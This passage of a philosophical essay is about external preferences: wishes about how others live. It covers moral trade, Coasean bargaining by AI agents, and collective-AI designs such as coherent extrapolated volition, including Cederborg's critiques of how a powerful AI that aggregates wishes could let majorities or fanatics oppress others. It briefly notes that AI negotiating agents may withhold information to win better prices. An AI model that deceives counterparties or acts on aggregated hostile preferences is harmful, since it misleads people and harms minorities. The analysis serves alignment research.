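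Liberals reply that a neighbour's time and attention belong to the neighbour, unlike the grass on a shared field, which belongs to the village. Someone who wants conversation has no more right to other people's company than Daniel has to a full church. A similar argument took place over Quebec, where most immigrants' children attend French-language schools under a 1977 law. The philosopher Charles Taylor defended such measures as a way to ensure that later generations will still include French speakers. Jürgen Habermas answered that cultures can't be preserved the way endangered species are, because a culture stays alive only if its members can decide whether to carry it on.

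Frischmann and Selinger discuss later generations, who have not yet made a choice. They argue that even if most people wanted to build the machine, that would not justify building it, because people's preferences depend on the technology they grew up with. They describe this as a clash between liberalism and paternalism. But the same argument could be used against people who refuse the machine, since they learned their preference too. Frischmann and Selinger concede this but still think that people who have free will may not deny it to their descendants. That claim is attractive, but it rests on a view about what makes a human life good, and strict neutrality would keep such views out of public decisions.

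Liberals can't avoid every such decision either. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka observed that a state can do without an official church but not without a language, because its courts and schools have to use one. A town must also decide whether its main square is for markets or for quiet, and what its children will read. It can soften these choices by providing interpreters or holding the market only on Saturdays, and if machines make such accommodations cheap, it can offer far more of them. Living apart helps people who want different squares, but it does less for the last Welsh speakers, who need others to speak the language with them, or for someone who cares what people everywhere are becoming.

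### The four cases compared

| | Children | Animals | Digital minds | Shared surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a third being with claims? | Yes | Disputed for pigs; no for meat grown from cells | Unknown, and hard to test | Usually not, apart from later generations |
| Can it consent or leave? | Not at first, then gradually | No | Its maker may have designed its consent, and its owner controls the computer | Adults can leave, but cannot take the language or the company with them |
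| Does living apart end the dispute? | Only for the adults | No for pigs; largely for cultivated meat | No, and it hides any mistreatment | Sometimes, if enough like-minded people move together |
| Who decides what is owed? | Parents, within limits set by the state, and increasingly the child | Voters, legislatures and courts, with no vote for the animals | Owners by default, unless lawmakers step in | Everyone together for language, schools and public space |
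| What neutrality settles | Many differences between decent upbringings | Whether adults may buy cultivated meat | The treatment of programs known to feel nothing | Which private habits adults may keep |
| Where it presupposes an answer about moral status | Rarely, except over embryos | Whether farming pigs is a private matter | Whether privacy covers what an owner does to a program | Rarely |
| Where people must decide in common | The minimum that every child is owed | The minimum for any animal that counts | Which systems to protect, and how far to search for them | The language of the courts, the use of the square and what schools teach |

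## Bargains between people who want each other to live differently

People who disagree about what a pig or a child is owed can sometimes make a deal without persuading each other or winning a vote. Ruth could agree to change something about how she lives if Daniel changes something too.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that fight poverty. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat mainly because it is convenient. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. He accepts, though neither has changed their mind about anything, and either can end the deal at any time. By making a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars more a year to the poor,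 and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

Ord calls this a moral trade, meaning one that differences in people's moral views make possible. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, defines the term more narrowly. If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, Pelc calls it an ordinary trade, because neither wants the other to live differently. On Pelc's definition, moral trade is always a trade in external preferences.

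People can trade even when they hold opposite views on the same subject. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side spends money better. Suppose each believes that their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two original gifts as equivalent to a single $500 gift to their own side, and should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side.

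Ruth and Daniel could gain from a deal of this kind if both had to keep it. When Daniel ate only pork grown from cells and wanted Ruth in church, neither changed how they lived, although each would have been better off by 1 if both had done what the other wanted.

It is hard to make sure that both people keep the bargain. Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul has stopped eating meat. Friends can ask each other, and strangers could put money in escrow that a cheat would forfeit. She also needs counterfactual trust, or confidence that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. If he was about to do so, she gets nothing in return for keeping her side. Contract law cannot help with this, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done.

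The best-known real moral trades are vote swaps. Before the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched supporters of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in closely fought states with Democrats in safe states, so that each could vote for the other's candidate where it would help most. A federal appeals court later ruled the practice legal. In 2012, a website called Repledge tried to match Republican campaign donations with Democratic ones and send both to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the site's legal questions, while Pelc reports that the commission approved it and that the founder ran out of money.

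Countries make bargains like this too. In 1987 the environmental group Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected areas of the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since then.

### Coase and the starting right

Victoria was lucky to have a friend who wanted something she could easily give. Often one side can offer only money. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient result whoever holds the legal right at the start. A result is efficient if no further deal could make one person better off without making another worse off.

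Suppose closing the shed is worth $600 to Ruth, and keeping it open is worth $400 to Daniel. If Daniel has a right to keep pigs, Ruth can pay him $500 to stop, and each gains $100. If Ruth has a right to a street without pigs, Daniel would offer her at most $400 to waive it, and she would refuse. The shed closes either way, but Daniel gets the $500 only if he has the right to keep pigs.

So the law decides who pays whom, even if it does not decide whether the shed stays open. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay on how AI could help people settle such disputes, Seb Krier calls the choice of starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". Krier adds that the starting right can also change the result, because wealth affects what people will pay and because people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it.

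The wealth effect could become very large under abundance. In the earlier model where each person gets utility −1/c from consuming c, suppose again that the shed lowers Ruth's utility by 0.02 and that losing it would lower Daniel's by 0.01:

| Income of each | Daniel has the right to keep pigs | Ruth has the right to forbid them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She would pay up to 0.0196 and he would accept 0.0101, so the shed closes | He would pay up to 0.0099 and she wants 0.0204, so the shed closes |
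| 100 | She would pay up to 67, but no sum is enough for him, so it stays open | He would pay up to 50, but no sum is enough for her, so it closes |

When both people are poor, they reach the same outcome whoever starts with the right, as Coase predicted, but when both are rich, whoever starts with the right keeps it. If private wants level off as sharply as this, abundance makes money less useful for settling quarrels about how people live, so the law matters more.

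Abundance could also take away what people now trade with. Victoria can offer Paul help for the poor only while there are poor people. If machines ended poverty, Paul would get what he wanted from her without giving up meat. But according to Pelc, as material goods add less to a rich country's welfare, its people become more willing to give some up to have workers or forests abroad treated in ways they approve of. Both effects could occur, and then more people would want to trade for changes in other people's conduct, while fewer would need what was offered in return.

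### Bargaining by AI agents

Coase knew that people who bargain usually have to find one another, agree on terms and check that everyone complies. Economists call these efforts transaction costs, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce them dramatically. An agent acting for its user can look for partners, hold many negotiations at once, and keep negotiating long after a person would have given up. Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to make it easier to detect fraud and to commit credibly to contracts. They write that if transaction costs fell to zero, the main remaining question would be what each party starts with. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, says AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

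In Krier's example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays or chooses another street. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices at once. Krier also wants agents to negotiate over the look of a neighbourhood, which partly involves what residents want other people to build.

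A small live trial took place in June 2026, when several hundred people came to a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, for between a few days and a few weeks. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, everyone who stayed for more than a day could claim an AI agent that had information about what they cared about and could negotiate with other people's agents. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* explains that the organisers had also planned for the agents to negotiate community decisions. It was an easy test of bargaining over external preferences, because people who choose to stay in the same experimental village probably have few serious objections to how the others live.

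AI agents should help most with factual trust. They could check receipts, hold money in escrow and notice when Paul orders a steak. They would help much less with counterfactual trust. Paul's own agent might be able to predict whether he was about to become a vegetarian, but it works for Paul, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information when that gets their users a better price.

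When AI makes bargaining easier, it also makes complaining easier. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI already lets people flood employers with tailored job applications, which makes it harder to pick the right candidate. Daniel could receive a million offers and objections about his pigs from people who would never have bothered to write a letter.

### Whether people would agree to trade

Pelc tested people's willingness to bargain in two survey experiments with more than 4,300 Americans. In the first, 2,244 respondents each imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting someone who planned to give $100 to the other side. Half considered Democratic and Republican causes, and half considered groups for and against abortion rights. In the scenario, a friend suggests that they both give the money to a charity the respondent has chosen, such as a children's hospital. In the party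 version 86% agreed, and in the abortion version 73% did.

Pelc then made the trade less attractive in a second study, conducted between 1 and 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign. The upkeep of public parks replaced the chosen charity, but 83% of the 2,139 Democrats and Republicans surveyed still accepted.

People with strong views were less willing. In the second study, 78% of strong partisans accepted, compared with 88% of moderates. Pelc's explanation is that committed partisans expect a randomly chosen opponent to care less than they do, so they feel that they are giving up more than they get. Pelc's own formula points towards a different explanation. It gives a respondent's utility as

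U = γ × (own side's gift − other side's gift) + α × (money for parks)

where γ measures how strongly the respondent feels about politics and α how much they value parks. If both people give to their parties, the gifts cancel and U is 0. If both give to parks, U is 200α. The gain from a deal that both sides keep is therefore the same for a fanatic and a moderate.

The risk that the other person will cheat matters more to people with strong feelings. Suppose α is 0.5 and there is a 10% chance that Taylor secretly gives to the other party. For someone with a γ of 1, agreeing is worth 85 on average. For someone with a γ of 20, it is worth −105, because being betrayed, though unlikely, would be so painful. This fits what respondents told Pelc when asked what might make them think twice. Distrust of Taylor was the most common specific worry, chosen by 27% in the party version and 23% in the abortion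 version, and it weighed most on people with strong views.

Moral discomfort was less common and varied by subject. Only 4% said that a deal over party donations would betray their beliefs, compared with 12% for abortion. Some respondents first read a short text on how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc had expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing to trade. The effect appeared among people who judge acts mainly by duties and rules, but not among those who judge mainly by consequences.

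The results are encouraging, but the money was imaginary, and people are often more generous with imaginary money. And the trades required very little of respondents, who only redirected a gift, whereas Daniel would have to change what he eats and Ruth how she spends her Sundays. Pelc also warns that such trades get harder to find as politics polarises, because they need a subject that one side cares about and the other doesn't. There are fewer such subjects when views on diet, religion and guns all follow party lines.

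Pelc also tested whether a completed trade makes people more tolerant of the other party. The abstract of a conference version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that it may, but in the full draft the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Goods that everyone wants

Deals between two people do little to fulfil wishes that millions of people share. If billions of people want a distant galaxy to hold a flourishing civilisation and one comes to exist, all of them get what they wanted, whether or not they paid for it. Forethought calls this a moral public good and has modelled how much people would spend on one.

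The model is the one described earlier, in which 10 billion people have $10,000 each. A person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what they spend on basics, y is what they spend on private luxuries that nobody else values, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. A person acting alone gets five billion times as much from a dollar of y as from a dollar of g, so the shared good gets nothing.

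Now suppose they can all bind themselves to give equally. Each dollar a person gives then brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person, twice what the dollar would be worth spent on luxuries. People give up luxuries and cut their basics from $400 to $100, so the shared good gets $99 trillion of the world's $100 trillion. Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505, with no change in how selfish anyone is.

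The result holds only if at least 5 billion people join the agreement. With fewer, people would get less from giving a dollar to the shared good than from spending it on luxuries. Forethought therefore argues for spreading power widely, since a dictator with the same tastes would spend almost everything on private luxuries. The result also depends on people's values. If they always devote a fixed fraction of their income to moral causes, as many seem to do today, coordination does not raise the total they give.

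### When some people hate the good

In Forethought's model, everyone likes the shared good. The following calculation, which is not Forethought's, keeps the same numbers but supposes that 60% of people value each dollar spent on something, such as a campaign to end pork-eating everywhere, at 5 × 10⁻¹², and that the other 40% dislike it just as much.

If the 6 billion supporters each give a dollar, each of them gains 6 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.03. That is more than the 0.025 they would each get by spending the dollar on a luxury, so they fund the campaign. But for every dollar spent, the supporters together gain 0.03 and the opponents together lose 0.02. The net gain of 0.01 is less than the 0.025 from a luxury, so the campaign leaves the population as a whole worse off even though the supporters are better off.

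If the majority can also tax the opponents to pay for the campaign, the loss is larger:

| | Each supporter's utility | Each opponent's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody coordinates | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Supporters pool their own money | 308 | −32 | 172 |
| The majority taxes everyone | 505 | −485 | 109 |
| Opponents pay supporters to stop | 308 | 188 | 260 |

The last row shows Coase's solution. The opponents would each have to pay about $2,900, enough to give every supporter about $1,930 for dropping the campaign. These payments restore the original average but leave the opponents poorer than if the supporters had never organised. The opponents would also have to coordinate to raise the money.

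With each person's strength of feeling fixed at this level, supporters will fund the good whenever they make up more than half the population, but the total improves only when they make up more than three quarters. Between those two points, better coordination makes things worse. If both sides cared twice as much, the two points would fall to a quarter and five eighths. (This adds up everyone's utility and counts external preferences in full. A planner who left them out would see only people giving up luxuries and getting nothing.)

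In the original example, the opponents would not fight back, because pooling their money gives them only 0.02 per dollar. If both sides cared twice as much, and a dollar on one side undid a dollar on the other, the supporters would spend about $60 trillion and the opponents about $39 trillion. Nearly $79 trillion of that would cancel out, much as Rebecca's and Christopher's donations would have. Both sides would gain from withdrawing equal amounts, if they could trust each other.

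Forethought accepts that some coalitions will fund things that others dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, but doubts that this will outweigh the benefits, because most people's values are not directly opposed. That is plausible for preferences about distant civilisations, art or the relief of poverty, but less so for moralistic preferences, because when someone wants people everywhere to stop doing something, the people doing it usually want to continue.

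### Free riders

People who all want the same thing may still fail to pay for it, because each would rather the others paid. Economists call this free-riding. One remedy is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, but if 90% is enough, each person may hope to be among the 10% who don't sign.

Forethought calculates how often such contracts would succeed. In one example, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good as much as a cent spent on themselves, and the contract needs 900 signatures at $1 each. Every signer would get $9 worth of benefit for $1, yet the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value spending on the good at a hundred-thousandth of spending on themselves, each signer would get $900 worth of benefit for $1, but the chance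 of success is about 0.001%.

More intelligent parties might not solve the problem. If people expect a deal that asks everyone who cares about a good to contribute, they have a reason to alter themselves so that they stop caring. They can then avoid contributing while others provide the good they used to want, but if everyone does this, nobody provides it. The designer of the deal could promise to require contributions from anyone who had ever cared, but people could alter themselves before the promise was made.

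Forethought concludes that taxation is the best method for now. This seems right for goods that nearly everyone wants, but the table suggests it is wrong when people's wishes conflict, because a tax forces 40% of people to finance what they hate. A government could require more than a bare majority before it spends on moral causes. In the example, a threshold of three quarters would block the campaign and still allow the civilisation that everybody wanted.

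### Offence as a source of income

If people can sell their consent, some will pretend to object more than they do. Suppose Ruth has a legal right to forbid anyone on her street to eat pork grown from cells, and Daniel, who lives there, would pay up to $40 to eat it. Even if she doesn't mind at all, she can act disgusted and ask for $39.

Faster negotiation does not remove this problem, because only Ruth knows how much she minds. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two people's valuations are private, and neither can be sure that a deal is worth making, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy will always produce the efficient result. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) likewise argues that Coasean methods falter when the cost of an externality is uncertain or disputed. An inspector can't measure disapproval the way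 they can measure smoke, so the only evidence of it is the word of the person who disapproves.

People can also teach themselves to be really offended. Ruth might join a group that meets every week to dwell on how disgusting pork is, and after a year she might truly need $39. A perfect lie detector would not help Daniel then, because she would no longer be lying. The free rider who learns not to care does the reverse, and both are responding sensibly to a rule that attaches money to their feelings.

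To deter inflated claims, Krier proposes that neighbours could state their minimum prices privately to a shared bargaining club, which would make a single offer at a common price. Someone who asked for too much would risk losing the deal without raising their own payment. This works if no one person's figure affects the price much, but if every neighbour has a veto, the person with the highest demand can still raise it. Krier would also charge people a regular fee on the price they claim, to make exaggeration expensive. But the fee would be just as heavy for a devout neighbour who honestly cannot name a price as for a fraud.

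Another defence is to give Daniel the right to eat what he likes. Ruth then gains nothing by feigning disgust, because she would be the one paying, but Daniel could gain by pretending to love pork. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this would not make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers were making things worse. This is too optimistic when there are many buyers, because Ruth gets the whole benefit of closing one shed, while most of the harm from encouraging new sheds falls on later buyers. She may therefore make the offer anyway.

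Still, it is easier to pretend to be offended than to pretend to want pigs. To be paid for giving up pigs, Daniel must actually keep some, which takes work. Claiming offence takes no work, and any number of strangers can claim it about the same shed. Where no third being has a claim, this is a good reason to give the right initially to the person whose conduct is at issue.

### Threats

A person who keeps pigs only to be paid to stop is close to making a threat. Suppose Daniel doesn't want a second shed, which would cost him $5 to run, but he knows that Ruth would pay $20 to prevent it, so he announces that he will build one. If Ruth always pays, he makes $20 without building anything, but if everyone knows that she never pays, he has no reason to build.

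A policy of never paying therefore protects Ruth from threats, but it also rules out honest bargains with farmers who really want to keep pigs. To tell the two apart, she needs to know what Daniel would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. Contracts and monitoring don't establish that, so she has to trust him about it. AI agents might make her refusal more credible, but they could equally do the same for his threat, since the ability to commit to a promise is also the ability to commit to a threat.

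Threats would be much easier to make with digital minds. Someone with a home computer might create a thousand simulated people and demand money not to hurt them. People who care most about suffering would be the obvious targets of such threats.

Forethought notes that coordination may also make it easier to threaten a whole group with something that all its members dislike. It does not expect coordination to leave the group worse off on balance by the group's own standards, but it warns that people who care mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes would bear the risk without sharing much of the gain.

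### What people will not sell

Some people refuse to put any price on their convictions. In the rich version of the model, Daniel turned down every offer because more money could do so little for him. Others refuse because they find the offer itself insulting. In *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026) review research on markets that many people find objectionable, including steep price rises in emergencies. They find that support for different policies depends partly on whether institutions can separate paying people from deciding who gets the goods. A similar separation might help in moral trade. Ruth might refuse cash for going to church but agree if Daniel gave up pork, because that would serve a cause she believes in.

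Ord argues that people with strict moral rules can still find plenty to trade. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to make animals suffer should see some value in getting others to stop, whatever their motives. People who think it wrong to break promises may even make the best trading partners, since others can rely on them.

Motives are a bigger obstacle when one person wants the other to have a particular motive. Daniel wants Ruth to worship God, but if she sits in church because he has stopped eating pork, she is not worshipping. Ord finds a partial answer in Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things, even if they begin for the wrong reasons. Ruth might come to believe what she hears every Sunday, but she could foresee that, and it might be her best reason to refuse the bargain.

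### Those who are not at the table

The easiest deal for Ruth and Daniel may be one that neither of them has to live with. Daniel could close the shed if Ruth sends her son to church. Both would call this an improvement, since Ruth would get what she wants for the pigs and Daniel what he wants for the boy, and no money would change hands. But the boy would have to sit in church without having been asked.

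A bargain is efficient only for the people who take part in it. The pigs gain from this deal, but only because Ruth cares about them and has something Daniel wants. If she moved away or ran out of things to offer, the shed would reopen. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse by the standards of people outside it. He thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, because many trades will also please outsiders. This offers some reassurance to outsiders who can make trades themselves, but pigs can't, and neither can digital minds whose owners control the computers they run on.

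Krier accepts that some things should not be for sale, and lets the state set the limits within which agents may bargain. The law could also appoint a guardian to bargain for those who cannot. If a guardian for the pigs held the starting right, the guardian could refuse to let Daniel keep any, or could agree to a few in return for straw and open ground. But Daniel would have no reason to deal with the guardian until a court or legislature had decided that pigs have claims, and he and Ruth cannot settle that by trading with each other.

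## One AI that acts on everyone's wishes

Developers could build one very powerful AI, compute its goal from the wishes of the whole population, and let it act, instead of leaving people to vote or trade. Such a collective AI could close Daniel's shed without his agreement or a court order. What happened to him and everyone else would depend on how the AI combined people's wishes, including their wishes about one another.

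### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known design comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His starting point is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his "volition", and working it out is "extrapolating" it. The AI would do this for everybody:

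1. It models the mind of each living person.
2. It predicts what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further together with other people.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
4. It acts on those wishes and leaves the rest alone.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account written largely by Yudkowsky, gives an example of the last two steps. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would not interfere with those.

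Extrapolation should remove some hostile wishes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but he really acts out of hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred became the person he hopes to be, the plan would horrify him, so the AI would not count it as part of his volition. Ruth and Daniel might also quarrel less if they knew everything the AI knew, including how much pigs feel.

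Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, and preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Arbital adds a parliament, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each person's delegate can use limited influence on whatever matters most to that person. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once they had a superintelligent AI to provide for them, so a small minority who cared a great deal should be able to protect the animals. Under this plan, Ruth would not need most people on the street to agree with her.

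The plan does not guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky declined to write a list of them, saying that if he wrote ten he would get at least three wrong. He admitted that if only 20% of people turned out to be kind, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. His main safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve that outcome or shut the AI down, but could not edit the outcome.

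### A majority with nothing to lose

Thomas Cederborg studies what could go wrong if developers succeeded in giving an AI the goal they intended. He doubts that any rule for combining people's wishes would make a collective AI safe. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) begins with majority rule. Voting theorists often require that an option win if it would beat every other option in a two-way vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option would beat every other by 51 to 49, so any AI that follows the rule must choose it, however desperate the minority is.

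Real majorities seldom behave like this, partly because oppression is difficult and risky. People who care only a little will not risk a civil war, and courts or soldiers may refuse to cooperate. A sufficiently powerful AI could oppress a minority without the majority sacrificing or risking anything, so even a weak preference would be enough to bring it about.

The example needs an unusually united majority. If the 51% disagreed about anything else they cared about more, the minority could support some of them on that issue in return for mercy. Cederborg thinks united majorities may be more likely among extrapolated people, especially if many of them see sharing the majority's values as good in itself.

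### How one person can outvote billions

A collective AI could add up how strongly people feel about each option instead of counting votes. It needs a common scale, since otherwise people whose preferences are expressed in larger numbers would count for more. One method rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely a person's utilities are spread across the options. The AI then picks the option with the highest total.

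Cederborg describes Bob, who gives the highest possible value to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others. If there are N options, rescaling puts Bob's favourite above the rest by N/√(N − 1), which is close to √N. Now take people who find half of the options good and the other half bad. After rescaling, their good options are worth 1 and their bad ones −1, so the gap is 2 however many options there are. Suppose that they all think Bob's favourite is bad, and that they agree on a good alternative:

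| Number of options | Gap for Bob | Opponents Bob can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | About 50 |
| 10²² | 10¹¹ | About 50 billion |

The case in the last row is plausible because the AI's most important decision is what kind of AI should succeed it, and there are a huge number of possible designs. In one family of designs that Cederborg mentions, each person's delegate gets some number of votes between 0 and 10²⁰. Varying the votes of only two delegates gives more than 10⁴⁰ designs. Ordinary people would find huge numbers of these almost equally good, but Bob accepts only one, so he gets his way no matter what he wants done to everyone else.

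Researchers developed this method mainly for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has a few actions to choose from. With so few options, Bob's advantage is small. It also depends on the scale the AI uses. If the AI set everyone's best option at 1 and their worst at 0, Bob would have no more influence than anyone else.

### Bargaining against a lottery

The parliament was supposed to prevent such results by making majorities negotiate. Delegates bargain as if any failure to agree would be settled by a lottery among them, with the AI carrying out the winner's favourite plan. The lottery never takes place, but the prospect of it gives a majority a reason to compromise, since even a small minority would have some chance of winning.

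It also rewards people for wanting to do harm. Cederborg's example is Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. Suppose there are 100 people, and the other 99 agree on a plan worth 100 to each of them. If the talks fail, each of them has a 99% chance of getting 100 and a 1% chance of whatever Bill would do:

| Value of Bill's plan to each of the others | Expected cost of Bill's 1% chance | What each expects if talks fail | The most each would give up for a deal |
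|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| −1,000 | 10 | 89 | 11 |
| −100,000 | 1,000 | −901 | 1,001 |

In the top row, Bill would only leave the others with nothing, and he can ask each of them for 1, which is a hundredth of what they have. In the bottom row, they would accept a guaranteed outcome worth −900 to each of them, which is nearly as bad as the plan they feared in the middle row. Bill also has to like the deal. He might if he prefers a guaranteed milder punishment to a slim chance of the worst one, or if he would give up the punishment for a large share of the galaxies.

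Bill would hurt the others even if nobody ever paid him to stop, so he is not making a threat in the usual sense. A reputation for never giving in, which can deter bluffers, therefore won't deter him.

The rule would also distort politics among people who seem to be on the same side. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* compares two animal rights activists. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff sounds just like Todd, but he really wants other people to have the right morals, and he thinks they should be punished if they go on eating meat after hearing all the arguments. Jeff would have far more influence than Todd because other people's delegates would give up more to avoid that punishment. He would have more influence than Ruth for the same reason. If she won the lottery, she would close Daniel's shed and he would lose only his pigs, so his delegate would give up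 little to avoid it.

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. In a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023, he considers a case in which 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven would be good. The other 99% would then expect about as much harm as good from the lottery, so they would let the 1% take the entire future in exchange for being left alone. He agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery as a starting point.

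His example relies on hell being much worse than heaven is good. If the worst Bill could do were worth −100 to each of the others, they would expect 98 without a deal, and Bill could demand only 2. One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thinks that minds designed for happiness, unlike minds that evolved, might have about as much capacity for joy as for suffering. The AI's designers could also cap how bad any outcome can count as. Cederborg objects that a clever AI could nearly always think of something far worse than a given harm, so the cap would misrepresent what people want, protecting them from Bill by making their delegates understate how much they fear him.

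Removing the lottery takes away Bill's advantage, but then a united majority has no reason to negotiate and can again do whatever it likes to everyone else.

### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. A very capable AI would find ways around most of the obstacles to its goals, so its goals regarding any one person matter most to that person. In a population of billions, nobody has any real influence over those goals. Cederborg proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

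In another example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer him to stop liking it, and they feel as strongly as he does. Nobody, including Dave, cares about autonomy as such, and the AI can change him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while an AI that gives him real influence over wishes that concern him will leave him alone. No design can do both, so Cederborg would give up on building an AI that does what the group wants.

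Cederborg argues that this would not defy the will of humanity, because humanity has no will until somebody chooses a rule for settling disagreements. Different rules would create different wills, some controlled by Bob and others by Bill. A group's will may also not be good for its members, just as a person who wants to live on as a computer program may not want their cells to survive. This part of the argument is persuasive, but Cederborg goes too far in adding that an ordinary person would have no reason to expect such an AI to want to help them. Most people wish others well more often than not, which is some reason for hope, although the examples of Bob and Bill show how a badly chosen rule can give control to the few who don't.

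Under one suggested version of the remedy, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Bill's wish fails both tests. But Daniel's wish that Ruth go to church for the good of her soul seems to pass the first, so the rule would exclude moralistic preferences but allow many paternalistic ones. If the rule used Ruth's own idea of her well-being, it would exclude Daniel's wish too. The AI would then be close to the society in Mori's theorem, which defers to people about their own lives and sometimes has to reject what everyone prefers.

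The rule also needs a way to tell whom a preference is about. A wish that the whole village speak Welsh is about every villager, and if each of them could block it, nobody could act on shared wishes of this kind. Cederborg accepts that it will often be unclear whether a design has the feature, and claims only that the feature is necessary for safety, not sufficient. It is mainly useful for ruling out designs that clearly lack it.

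Yudkowsky had already considered starting from individual wishes and decided against it. He argued that a collective process could later choose to give individuals control over their own lives, but an individual process could not switch to a collective one. Programmers who started with an individual process would therefore have to define what an individual is, and how individuals may affect one another, correctly on the first try. This is a serious worry, but a collective process can be just as irreversible. If its first decision were Bill's bargain, people might never get the chance to choose individual control.

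### Filters and vetoes

Designers could instead discard hostile preferences, as Harsanyi proposed for antisocial ones. Arbital describes a filter in case most people turn out to be selfish. The project's contributors would get an extrapolated vote on whether the result was too horrible to allow. If they rejected it, the AI would start again without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. Anyone who objected would have a weak case, since the excluded part of them would have done the same to everyone else.

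The filter would remove a sadist's wishes, but it might miss someone who takes no pleasure in suffering and thinks justice requires it. Cederborg's fanatics, for example, want heretics punished because they think it would be wrong for an AI to leave them unpunished, and they would say they bear the heretics no personal ill will. A believer who thinks punishment saves the heretic's soul even cares about the heretic's welfare. If the filter misses one such person among the 100, the bottom row of the table still applies. Cederborg's remedy depends on sorting motives this way only when someone presents a preference as being for another person's own good.

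Another repair keeps the lottery but allows delegates to propose only changes that leave nobody worse off. Bill could then no longer ask for everyone else to suffer. Cederborg objects that in a population of billions, anything a powerful AI does will make someone worse off by their own standards, and so will doing nothing. Two people can be enough to rule out every proposal. Suppose one is a heretic and the other is a fanatic who thinks that an AI that spares heretics is evil, and that any world shaped by an evil AI is worse than a world without one. Punishing the heretic would make the heretic worse off, while sparing the heretic would make the fanatic worse off by the fanatic's standards, even if the AI also cured everybody's cancer.

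The conclusion follows only if people count as worse off when their external preferences are frustrated. If the rule covered only effects on each person's own life, a free cancer cure would harm nobody, and the AI could do many things. But it would then ignore Ruth's wish about the pigs as well as the fanatic's wish.

### Whether anyone would build it, and whether hatred would last

Developers may never build a collective AI. A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post argues that an AI that follows instructions is easier to make, and that the people building it would prefer it to serve their own goals rather than everyone's. A commenter on the earlier post argues that states with strong armies would not accept a deal that gave them less than they could take.

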